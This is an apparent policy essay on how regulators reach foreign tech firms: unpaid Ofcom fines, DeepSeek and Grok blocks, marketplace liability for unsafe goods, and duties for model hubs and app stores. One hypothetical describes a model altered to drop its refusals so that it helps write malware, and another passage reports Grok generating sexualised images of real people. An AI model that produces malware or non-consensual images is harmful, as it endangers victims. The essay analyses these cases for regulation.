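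The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case in September 2026 because foreign government agencies are generally immune from such suits. He wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its penalties, but he noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties.

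In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) treats this as the end of the matter. He is 4chan's lawyer and has an interest in that conclusion, but Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, came close to agreeing. She told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, there would be a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money".

Ofcom had imposed 31 fines in total on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from its head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. If a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise Ofcom has to find people and property abroad and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Griffiths adds that some providers deliberately incorporate in places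 where company registers reveal little.

A regulator that has collected little of what it has fined companies may still be able to make them pay. Ireland's data protection authority has levied about €4.5 billion and received barely €20 million, a smaller share than Ofcom has collected, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish courts must confirm the fines before it can collect them. But companies such as Google and Meta have large Irish operations, and they will have to pay whatever amount is upheld on appeal. Officials judging whether a fine will work should therefore look at what the developer owns or is owed in the territory. Courts in every EU member state can enforce the Commission's fines, so a developer with no EU office might still lose money that its European customers owe it.

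Some efforts have targeted managers instead of the company. The Dutch authority was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable or have them arrested on entering the EU, according to the trade magazine Computable (2024). In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose Clearview's executives to prison, especially if they travel to Europe. Neither effort has led to a known arrest or payment.

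Two other approaches to Clearview had more effect. Americans who sued under an Illinois law on biometric data won a settlement in 2025 worth a 23% stake in the company. And in 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview, which was easy because the police are in Sweden. An official who can't act against a developer may be able to act against its customers, or pass the evidence to an authority in the developer's home country.

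### Restricting access

A regulator can order a company to stop serving a country, ask app stores to remove its app, or have internet providers block its site. Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, a court can order businesses that support a site, such as payment or advertising firms, to stop doing so. If that has failed or would be unlikely to work, the court can order internet providers to block the site.

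In the EU, the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model, but the provider might ignore the request. If the provider has also built its own chatbot on the model, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot. Under the 2019 market surveillance regulation, these powers include requiring internet companies to restrict access to a website, but only against a serious risk and when nothing else works.

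Italy's data protection authority sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025, and the company's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but at least some people could still use the website.

In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 on the regulator's advice. People who already had the app kept it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, without consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers, published a privacy policy in Korean, let users keep their prompts out of training and added an age check. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

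In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to either stop unlawfully sending Germans' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The law requires the two companies to review such a report but lets them decide whether to remove the app, and neither is known to have done so.

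Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused a scandal in early January 2026 because people were using it to create sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January and found that the replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. On 14 January, X, the social network that hosts Grok, said it had stopped the chatbot from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on conditions. X's change had some effect, but journalists who tested Grok in February could still get sexualised images of real people in many cases.

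| Case | Demand | Response | Time | Did the product change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview, four EU countries | Delete Europeans' data, pay €95.7 million | Ignored it | Over four years since the first fine | No known change |
| 4chan, UK | Risk assessment, age checks, new terms, fines | Refused, and sued in the US | Over 18 months since the first notice | No |
| DeepSeek, Italian data authority | Explain its use of data, then stop | Denied that EU law applied | 2 days from questions to order | No, but the app left the stores |
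| DeepSeek, South Korea | Follow privacy law | Named an agent, admitted failings | 87 days from first questions to relaunch | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Berlin | Stop unlawful transfers or withdraw the app | Did not comply | 52 days from request to report | No known change |
| Grok, Indonesia | Prevent sexualised images of real people | Restricted image editing | Blocked for 22 days | Yes, in part |
| Grok, Malaysia | The same | The same | Blocked for 12 days | Yes, in part |

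### Did users and revenue make the difference?

Companies seem to obey regulators where they have customers to lose. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, so a European ban takes none away. By contrast, the owners of British pornography sites earn money from British visitors, and Ofcom says nearly 80% of the 100 most popular sites now have age checks. One provider introduced checks in September 2026 as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). Byrne says that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients.

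4chan is an exception, because it has British users and has changed nothing. Ofcom had fined it but had not asked a court to block it, and Byrne says the site has already accepted the risk of being blocked. 4chan also has lawyers working for free and a strong argument under the US Constitution, advantages that a company selling AI subscriptions might not have.

Revenue can't explain DeepSeek's responses either. Its chatbot was free in both Italy and South Korea, yet within three weeks the company rejected Italy's data authority and apologised to South Korea's. A better explanation is how much each authority asked for. The Korean regulator wanted a few minor changes and would let downloads resume once DeepSeek had made them. The Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data altogether. When Italy's competition authority asked DeepSeek for clearer warnings that its answers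 could be false, the company agreed to binding commitments and the case closed within seven months.

A company seems to comply when losing access to a country would cost it more than making the required change. Suppose a site owes a £594,000 fine and the chance of collection is 2%, about the share of Ofcom's fines that companies have paid. The fine then costs the site about £12,000 on average, probably less than checking every visitor's age. If a different company earns £1 million a year in a country and faces a one-in-four chance of being blocked there for a year, ignoring the authority costs it £250,000 on average.

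This explanation rests on a few cases, and Grok's can't be separated from other pressure because authorities in the UK and California opened investigations in the same week that X restricted the image tool. Ofcom also said it could seek to have X blocked, though only after clearing a "high bar" (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*).

None of these authorities asked a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities before release, or to delay a launch. Meeting those demands would cost far more than writing a privacy notice, and a developer with few local users may prefer to leave, as many do. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reports Dawes's evidence that, of the nine providers that had not paid Ofcom, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. If an AI developer leaves, people in the country can't easily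 use the model, but everyone else still can, including someone abroad who wants help attacking that country's hospitals.

### Objections to national blocking

People can get round most blocks with a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. An American suicide forum had blocked British visitors imperfectly. It closed the main gap after Ofcom fined it £950,000 and said it was preparing to ask a court for a block, but it has not paid the fine. Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) finds that VPN users can still get in, but that the vast majority of people in the UK can't.

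Blocking a service is enough to make a company lose ordinary customers, but it is much weaker protection against someone who wants help with a weapon, since that person will install a VPN. A block also does nothing about copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

**Blocking a model because its developer refuses to comply also disrupts its users.** Businesses may have built products on the model, and students may rely on it. South Korea limited the disruption by stopping only new downloads, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without blocking all of X. An authority can also give businesses a few weeks to switch, unless the danger is urgent.

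The most serious objection to blocking a foreign chatbot is that it threatens free expression. People use chatbots to find information, and a government with the power to block unsafe ones can also use it against a chatbot that describes a massacre the government denies. The usual reply is that a court should decide whether to block a chatbot, based on published evidence, and that the block should end when the company fixes the problem.

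These safeguards make blocking slower. Ofcom could not seek an order against the suicide forum once the forum had shut out most British users, because British law requires a continuing breach. It also can't seek one solely because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths suggests that Parliament could change both rules, make urgent orders easier to get, and let an order extend to copies of a site without a new hearing. Extending orders to copies is easy to defend, since a site could otherwise escape a block by changing its address. Blocking a site that has already complied is much harder to justify, and blocking for unpaid fines would punish users for the site's debt. Byrne calls the whole programme censorship, though he accepts that the UK has a "sovereign right" to block sites on its own networks.

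**Other governments may retaliate.** According to Byrne, two bills before the US Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators that target them. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. A small country that depends on American trade has to weigh this risk. It can strengthen its case by applying the same test to domestic and foreign models and by acting with other countries, as Indonesia and Malaysia did within a day of each other. It could also start with the app stores, payment firms and cloud providers that have offices on its territory, which would not require it to block anything.

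## Making marketplaces answer for unsafe goods

Authorities have most often pursued a local intermediary in place of an unreachable producer in cases involving online marketplaces, where outside traders sell goods to consumers. Someone in Lyon who orders a phone charger on Temu is usually buying from a trader in China with little money and no European office. If the charger starts a fire, suing the trader will probably cost more than it brings in, and a fine would go unpaid, like the ones on Clearview. Temu is much easier to reach. Its European company is in Dublin, and Temu has 130 million customers in the EU, according to Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *EU fines Temu €200M over unsafe toys, non-compliant products*.

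### Why the seller's assets matter

Suppose a charger has a 10% chance of causing damage worth 100, and a better component costing 4 would remove the danger. The expected damage is 10, so the component is worth its price. A rich seller who has to pay for all the damage will fit it. But a seller with assets of 20 can't lose more than 20, so it expects to pay only 2 (10% of 20) and leaves the component out.

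A solvent marketplace that has to pay for the damage expects to lose 10, so it will require the better component before listing the charger, even if it has to buy the component itself.

The seller has reason to buy the component once its assets reach 40, because 10% of 40 is 4, the component's price. That assumes every victim claims and wins. If only half do, the seller needs assets of 80 before buying the component is worthwhile. The marketplace's expected liability also falls when fewer victims claim. If two in three never claim, it expects to pay about 3.3, which is less than the component's price, so it has no reason to insist on the component. Making marketplaces liable therefore does little unless ordinary buyers can claim cheaply.

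Small AI developers can have the same weak incentive. If the Toronto firm in the earlier example has $5 million in assets and its model helps a criminal do $100 million of damage to a group of hospitals, the firm can lose at most a twentieth of what the hospitals lose.

### When liability for marketplaces helps

Economists call a seller who can't pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out when a platform should pay for the harm that such sellers leave unpaid. In the model, some sellers are safe and others harmful, and the platform can't tell them apart without checking. It can raise its fee on each sale, which may drive harmful sellers away, or pay for inspections, which catch some of them.

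In the charger example, one seller in five is harmful. Buyers ignore the danger and pay 9 for any charger. A safe seller spends 4 on the component and keeps 5, while a harmful seller keeps all 9. A harmful charger is worth 9 to its buyer but does 10 of expected damage, so each sale leaves society 1 worse off.

If sellers have assets of 20, a higher fee would drive out safe sellers before harmful ones. Safe sellers will pay a fee of up to 5, while harmful sellers will pay up to 7, which is what they have left after expected damages of 2. Only inspections can remove the harmful sellers, and a marketplace with no liability won't inspect, because it earns 5 on every harmful sale.

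If the marketplace has to pay the whole 80 that the seller can't, each harmful sale costs it 8 on average and brings in 5, so it gains 3 by blocking the sale. Society gains only 1, so the marketplace would spend too much on inspections. The best rule here makes the marketplace liable for 60, which is most of the unpaid damage but not all of it. Each harmful sale then costs it 6 on average and brings in 5, so it gains 1 by blocking the sale, the same as society.

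The fee starts to separate the two kinds of seller when they have enough to lose. Hua and Spier put the threshold at

ŵ = (α_b − α_g) / (θ_b − θ_g),

where α is what a seller earns on a sale before fees and damages, θ is the probability of harm, and b and g stand for harmful and safe sellers. For the chargers it is (9 − 5) / (0.1 − 0), or 40.

| Seller's assets | What an unregulated marketplace does | Best liability for the marketplace |
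|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Lets harmful sellers in and doesn't inspect | 60 when sellers have 20 |
| 40 to 50 | Could price harmful sellers out, but earns more by keeping them | At least 25 when sellers have 45 |
| Above 50 | Prices harmful sellers out for its own profit | None needed |

The last row gives the main condition under which the case for platform liability disappears. Spier (2023) wrote in slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, "If firms have deep pockets then just hold the firms liable."

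Liability can also be unnecessary, or even harmful, if buyers are well informed. Buyers who can see how carefully a marketplace checks its sellers, and who take the danger into account, will pay less for chargers from a careless one, so carelessness already costs the marketplace money. In the example, with sellers at 20, the best liability falls from 60 when buyers ignore the danger to 40 when they take half of the harm into account. It reaches zero when they take three quarters into account, and above that the marketplace inspects too much even without liability.

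But if buyers can't see the checks, a marketplace could save money on inspections without losing customers, and the best liability stays between 55 and 60 however careful buyers are. Shoppers on real marketplaces can see star ratings but not inspection budgets, and Hua and Spier point out that sellers manipulate reviews and that some buyers are afraid to leave negative ones. Fires also harm neighbours, whom buyers may not think about. For cheap electrical goods from distant traders, the case for some liability looks strong.

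*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third‐Party Goods?*, a paper in the *International Economic Review*, finds a weaker case for platform liability. In its model, sellers have less reason to invest in safety when the platform shares liability, so compulsory platform liability can help or hurt consumers. It is less likely to help when sellers are judgment-proof, whereas Hua and Spier find it most useful in that case. In Hua and Spier's main model, sellers can't become safer, so liability mainly affects whether the platform keeps the harmful ones out. In the other model, sellers decide how much to spend on safety.

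Fees cannot keep out sellers who have almost nothing to lose, so stopping them depends on effective inspection. A marketplace can buy a charger and test it for a modest sum. If it can't reliably tell dangerous goods from safe ones, holding it liable mostly raises the price of everything it sells.

### Five American rulings on Amazon

In most American states, a seller is strictly liable for a defective product, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Amazon argued that the sellers were the outside traders on its site, and courts were divided on whether it was right.

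| Case | Product | Who stored and shipped it | Was Amazon strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erie*, federal appeal court, Maryland law, 2019 | Headlamp that burned down a house | Amazon | No |
| *Oberdorf*, federal appeal court, Pennsylvania law, 2019 | Dog collar that broke and cost a woman the sight of one eye | The trader | Yes, but the full court set the ruling aside |
| *Bolger*, California, 2020 | Laptop battery that exploded | Amazon | It could be |
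| *Loomis*, California, 2021 | Hoverboard that caught fire | The trader | It could be |
| *McMillan*, Texas Supreme Court, 2021 | Remote control whose battery a toddler swallowed | Amazon | No |

In *Oberdorf*, neither the injured woman nor Amazon could find the trader. A panel of judges ruled that Amazon counted as a seller. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and sent the question to Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, but the parties settled before that court answered.

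The pattern comes from the courts applying different tests, not from differences in storage and delivery. Amazon had warehoused both the battery in the California case and the remote control in the Texas case, but it lost the first and won the second. Judges in Maryland and Texas looked for someone who had owned the product and passed that ownership on, and Amazon never owns other traders' goods. The law firm Buchalter (2026) reads the California rulings as depending on the platform's practical role in getting a product to the buyer. The *Loomis* court called Amazon "instrumental" in the sale and well placed to prevent accidents cheaply, which is close to the economic argument above.

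The ownership test gives more predictable results, but it lets a marketplace avoid liability by writing its contracts so that it never takes title to the goods. The California test is harder to avoid but also harder to apply to a new kind of business.

Amazon also relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) notes that this defense failed in *Bolger* because the claim concerned Amazon's own conduct, not anyone's speech.

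No federal law has settled whether online marketplaces are liable for defective products sold on them. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) wrote that state laws generally do not make marketplaces liable, and that traders may disappear after selling a defective product or, if they are abroad, ignore a lawsuit. So in many states, a person hurt by a marketplace product may still have nobody to sue who can pay damages.

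### Amazon and the American safety regulator

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees recalls, doesn't depend on state law. If it finds after a hearing that a product is substantially hazardous, it can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to warn the public and remedy the problem. In July 2021 it brought a case against Amazon over goods sold through Fulfilled by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores and ships products for third-party sellers.

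The case covered more than 400,000 items: faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's nightwear that broke federal flammability rules. Amazon accepted that they were hazardous. According to the CPSC, Amazon had sent buyers messages about a "potential" safety problem and given them credit to spend on its site.

In July 2024 the agency decided unanimously that Amazon was a distributor and that these steps were inadequate. A credit gives buyers no reason to return or destroy a faulty detector. Consumer Reports quotes the decision's point that a private message to the buyer doesn't reach someone who received the hairdryer as a gift or bought it second-hand.

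The final order, issued in January 2025, required Amazon to notify both buyers and the public, refund the full price to anyone who proved they had destroyed or disposed of the product, and report its progress monthly for five years, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

Amazon sued in March 2025 in a federal court in Maryland, arguing mainly that it was a logistics provider. The Consumer Product Safety Act exempts a business that only receives, holds or transports goods without taking title to them. Amazon wanted the statute read in line with the common law, in which a distributor owns what it distributes (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2025). Its complaint quoted the agency's former acting chairman as admitting that the statute was "not perfectly clear" on the point (Amazon, 2025).

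The word "solely" is a problem for that argument, because Amazon runs the shop, takes the customer's payment and handles returns, and a parcel company does none of these.

Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) reported that Amazon and the Consumer Product Safety Commission opened settlement talks in December 2025 and twice got more time from the judge. They still disagreed about whether Amazon was a distributor, whether it had already done enough, and whether the agency could make refunds conditional on proof that the product had been destroyed. Amazon had also raised constitutional objections to how the agency works.

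The talks did not end the case, and on 24 November 2026 the court gave the CPSC judgment without a trial and dismissed Amazon's suit, the CPSC announced. Since a June 2024 Supreme Court decision, American courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Amazon could not have lost merely because the CPSC's reading was reasonable. The company said it had already carried out many of the ordered remedies and was reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). Amazon has until late January to appeal.

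The ruling gives American officials a firm basis for ordering a marketplace to recall other sellers' goods, at least when it stores and ships them. It doesn't cover goods that a seller ships directly from abroad, as in *Loomis*, so a marketplace could reduce its exposure by running fewer warehouses. Officials also needed more than five years to win the case, even though Amazon agreed from the start that the products were dangerous.

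### The EU's rules for marketplaces and the Temu decisions

The EU has focused more on telling marketplaces what to do before anyone is hurt. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires marketplaces to register with the Safety Gate alert system, act on an authority's order within two working days, and deal with other reports of dangerous products within three. They must also tell buyers directly about recalls and suspend traders who often sell dangerous goods.

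The Digital Services Act adds traceability rules meant to stop sellers from vanishing. Before a trader can sell to EU consumers, the marketplace must collect its name, address, phone number, identity document, bank details and company registration number, plus a promise to sell only lawful goods. The marketplace must try to check that the details are reliable, and must suspend traders who don't correct false ones. If it learns that a product was illegal, it must tell everyone who bought it in the previous six months. Small marketplaces are exempt. The United States has had a narrower rule since 2023 for traders with at least 200 sales and $5,000 of revenue in a year.

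Traceability, such as having a trader's passport on file, makes the trader easier to find but no richer, so the seller with 20 in the example above would still leave out the component.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risk that their service spreads illegal goods. The largest penalty so far is the €200 million fine the Commission imposed on Temu on 28 May 2026 for breaching this duty (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It also did not consider how Temu's recommendations and deals with influencers could spread illegal products.

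An independent testing organisation bought goods on Temu for the Commission. A "very high percentage" of the "selected" chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that a child could choke on. The Commission did not give the percentages, and "selected" presumably means that the sample of chargers was targeted.

The fine comes to about €1.50 for each of Temu's EU customers. The Commission imposed it for a poor risk assessment, not for the chargers themselves, and took into account how serious the breach was, how many users it affected and how long it lasted. Such a fine doesn't rise with each further dangerous charger sold, as compensation would. But the Commission can impose it before anyone is injured and without a victim having to find a lawyer.

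On 17 November 2026 the Commission moved on to what Temu does about the risk. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* announced three provisional criticisms: weak product checks, weak content moderation and weak penalties for traders. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) has the details:

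- Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products, and often doesn't check the reports it gets.
- It classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but doesn't give them priority for physical checks.
- Its inspections and its human moderators have not kept pace with the growth in listings.
- A trader can commit many serious breaches before Temu suspends a store, and can then carry on through its other stores.

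Temu can reply before the Commission decides, and a fine could reach 6% of its worldwide turnover. In the first case, the fine came ten months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, the Commission would decide on these findings around September 2027.

These findings, if they stand, fit Hua and Spier's prediction of what a marketplace does when harmful sellers bring in fees and cost it nothing. Authorities could also turn them into two practical questions for any intermediary: how many of the products it calls high-risk has it physically tested, and did that number grow with its catalogue?

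### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will also change the rules on compensation, replacing those from 1985 for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, but not open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if it refuses.

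The Directive sets an order in which an injured person can look for someone to pay:

1. The manufacturer is liable wherever it is based, and so is the maker of a defective component.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable as well.
3. If the EU has neither an importer nor a representative, the fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a business that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the goods. Ordinary postal and parcel carriers don't count.
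4. If the injured person can't identify any of these in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.
5. A marketplace is liable on the same terms as a distributor, but only if it presented the product so that an average buyer would think the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, had supplied it.

If a scooter bought through an online marketplace catches fire in Lyon, the marketplace's liability depends on how the scooter was delivered. If the marketplace stored it in a French warehouse, packed it and sent it, and there is no importer or representative, the marketplace is liable as the fulfilment provider. If the trader posted it from Shenzhen, the marketplace is liable only if the listing made the marketplace look like the seller and it can't name anyone in the EU within a month. As under the American ruling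 on Amazon, running warehouses increases a marketplace's liability, even though warehouses are where it could most easily inspect the goods.

The rule for marketplaces also has a gap, as the charger example shows. A marketplace escapes liability by naming somebody in the EU, even if that person can't pay, such as an importer in Dublin with assets of 20. The rule deals with sellers nobody can find but not with sellers who have no money, although victims go uncompensated in both cases. Compulsory insurance for importers and representatives would close most of the gap, but the Directive doesn't require it.

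The chain is shorter for AI chatbots because they don't need to be stored or shipped. If a foreign developer sells an app and has no representative in the EU, a person injured by it may have to claim against the app's distributor or the platform that offered it. The Directive also covers only certain losses to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data. A hospital that loses money because of AI-written malware can't claim under it. A patient injured as a result could try, but would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to the injury.

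### The delayed European Product Act

The Commission also plans a European Product Act, which would update the common rules underlying these and other EU product laws, including those on market surveillance and on CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that goods meet EU requirements. The Commission had scheduled the proposal for the third quarter of 2026 but then delayed it. Parliament and the Council usually need a year or more to agree on a law of this size, so officials can't count on it before 2028.

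The main dispute is over what a marketplace should owe when nobody else in the EU is responsible for a product. BEUC, the consumer umbrella group, wants the marketplace to be liable in that case, so that buyers always have somebody to claim against. European toy makers, who compete with cheap direct imports, want much the same. Platform associations reply that the existing rules would work if authorities enforced them, and that a marketplace can't inspect millions of listings for goods it never handles. They also point out that the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post.

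The platforms are right that enforcement has been limited. Their point about having millions of listings to check is less convincing, because Temu had already identified the dangerous product categories and, according to the Commission's provisional findings, still didn't check them first. A duty to test a sample of high-risk products would not require general monitoring.

Marketplaces disagree about strict liability. In 2020 Amazon offered to support a California bill that would have made marketplaces strictly liable, provided that it applied to all of them regardless of business model. Etsy, a site for small craft sellers, opposed the bill, which failed. A large company can spread the cost of checks and claims over far more sales, so strict liability may strengthen the biggest marketplaces. Lawmakers could limit this effect by holding small platforms to a lower standard, but that would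 give sellers of dangerous goods a reason to move to them.

### Have unsafe goods become rarer?

Nobody appears to have measured the share of unsafe goods on any large marketplace in the same way before and after a change in the law, so it is not known whether such changes reduce it. The EU sweeps described earlier checked listings rather than products, and the Commission's test purchases on Temu were a single exercise.

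Some evidence suggests that holding marketplaces responsible has had little effect so far. The EU's traceability rules had applied to the largest platforms since 2023, but according to provisional findings, Temu was still letting traders who lost one store continue in another. Amazon's case is slightly more encouraging, since the company says it has carried out many of the ordered remedies. But there is no public count of how many of the 400,000 items buyers destroyed or returned, and some had been in people's homes for more than three years by the time of the final order.

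California and Texas courts reached opposite results within a year of each other, but comparing injuries from marketplace goods in the two states would show no effect from the California rulings even if there was one. Amazon sells largely the same goods in both states, so any extra care it took because of those rulings would have protected Texans too. The CPSC's national sample of hospital emergency visits also records the type of product involved but not where the patient bought it.

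The downsides are just as unclear. There seem to be no reliable figures on how many safe traders marketplaces have removed by mistake, how much prices have risen, or how many dangerous traders have moved to smaller sites or their own web shops. A marketplace's count of blocked listings doesn't provide these figures, because a trader can relist the same charger the next day.

An authority could fairly easily collect better evidence by buying products at random from the same few categories on the same marketplaces every year and publishing the share that failed. It would need about 360 products in each round to detect a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 30% with reasonable confidence. The Commission has already paid for test purchases of chargers and baby toys on Temu, and repeating them after Temu has changed its checks would be the cheapest way to start.

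## Placing duties on model hubs, app stores and cloud providers

AI developers depend on other businesses to reach their users. Even if DeepSeek tells an Italian regulator that European law doesn't apply to it, people still find its app through Apple or Google and its weights on Hugging Face. Model hubs, app stores and cloud providers can each detect and block different things.

| Intermediary | How concentrated | What it can see | What it can stop |
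|---|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | Hugging Face dominates outside China; Alibaba runs the main Chinese hub, ModelScope | The files, their description, download counts and the uploader's email address | New downloads |
| App stores | Apple and Google, almost everywhere except China | The seller's legal name, the app and its takings, but often not which model is inside | New installations, updates and payments within the app |
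| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly three-fifths of the market | Who pays, for how many chips and for how long | Training, and any service that runs on their machines |
| Payment firms | Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments outside China | The merchant's identity and total takings | Income from cards |

Microsoft's GitHub belongs partly in the first row. It blocks files over 100 megabytes in ordinary projects, so it hosts few large model weights but much of the code for altering models.

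Hugging Face requires little more than an email address to upload. Its rules ban unlawful material and sexual content made without consent, and anyone can report a model. It may then ask the uploader to change the model, restrict access or delete it. It also automatically scans uploads for malware. Chinese law, by contrast, requires platforms to verify the identity of people who post, usually through a phone number.

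Apple reviews every app before listing it, and by its own count rejected about 1.9 million of 7.7 million submissions in 2024. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a business that stores other people's material isn't liable for illegal items it doesn't know about, but it loses that protection if it fails to act promptly once it knows. Even the smallest host must provide a way to report illegal material. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a complaint from the person shown. The Act doesn't cover the models that make such images.

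### One harmful model under three duties

Suppose an account called "nightjar", identified to a model hub only by an email address, posts an open-weight language model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The model now helps people write working malware, and about 500 people download it each day.

If the hub must **remove models on notice**, it need not act until somebody complains. If a researcher reports the model on day ten and the hub deletes it two days later, about 6,000 copies remain in circulation. The work falls mostly on whoever looks for harmful models, since the hub only has to read the complaint. Nightjar can repost the model from another account. The hub can block identical files by their digital fingerprint, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint.

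The notice also has to allege something illegal. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Removing refusals takes almost none, so nightjar would probably have no duties under the AI Act. The hub could still delete the model under its own rules, and would tend to do so even in doubtful cases, because it earns nothing from a free model and risks a lawsuit if the complaint was right. Rivals and pranksters can exploit that caution. The Digital Services Act requires the hub to give its reasons, and larger hubs to hear appeals, but an unpaid hobbyist may not bother to appeal.

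A duty to **identify the uploader or be liable in its place** would resemble the rule for distributors in the EU's new Product Liability Directive. If an automated identity check costs €2 and 500,000 accounts upload models, the hub pays about €1 million once. Nightjar might give a false name, as some traders on European marketplaces did, or decide not to upload. If it gives its real name, an authority can send it an order, but the 6,000 copies would remain. The hub would also lose lawful uploads from people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher whose government dislikes the subject.

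Being liable in the uploader's place would be much more expensive for the hub. Unlike the marketplace in the charger example, a hub earns nothing when someone downloads a free model. If one listing in 100,000 led to a €10 million claim, each listing would cost the hub €100 on average, and the hub would have good reason to delete every model whose uploader it couldn't identify. Lawmakers could limit these deletions by requiring identification only for popular models. With a threshold of 10,000 downloads, the hub would have to freeze nightjar's model on day 20, but the rule would never affect most hobbyists.

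**Checking every model before listing** would catch the most problems but also be the most expensive option. Hugging Face grew from one million to two million models at about 3,000 a day. At $200 per short test, checking every new model at that rate would cost about $219 million a year. Testing only the 1% built on the most capable models would cost about $2.2 million a year, which the hub could pass on to uploaders or paying customers.

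Testing uploads with a simple set of malicious requests would probably expose nightjar's model, because it refuses nothing. But suppose one upload in 1,000 is dangerous, and the test catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Out of 3,000 uploads a day, it would stop about three dangerous models and 60 harmless ones. Some of the correctly flagged models would have lawful uses, since security testers and novelists often want a model that doesn't refuse. Nightjar could also avoid the test by posting a short program that removes a model's refusals instead of posting the finished model.

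### Fake nude images in the app stores

Apple and Google use both checks and removals, so apps that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude show how well these measures work. Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if they are meant as a joke, according to 9to5Mac.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog's research arm, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could make sexualised images of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026). Particle.news' *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI ‘Nudify’ Apps* cites estimates that people had downloaded the apps 705 million times and spent $117 million in them. The stores take up to 30% of this spending, so they earned at most about $35 million. The download figure overstates the problem because it counts everyone who installed an app, whatever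 they used it for.

AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026) reports that Apple said it had removed 28 apps after the researchers and the broadcaster CNBC contacted it. The researchers could confirm only 24, a number that Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* (2026) attributes to Apple. By either count, Apple removed between half and three-fifths of the apps reported to it. It later restored two after their developers revised them. Google said only that it had suspended several. There seems to be no count of apps that came back under another name.

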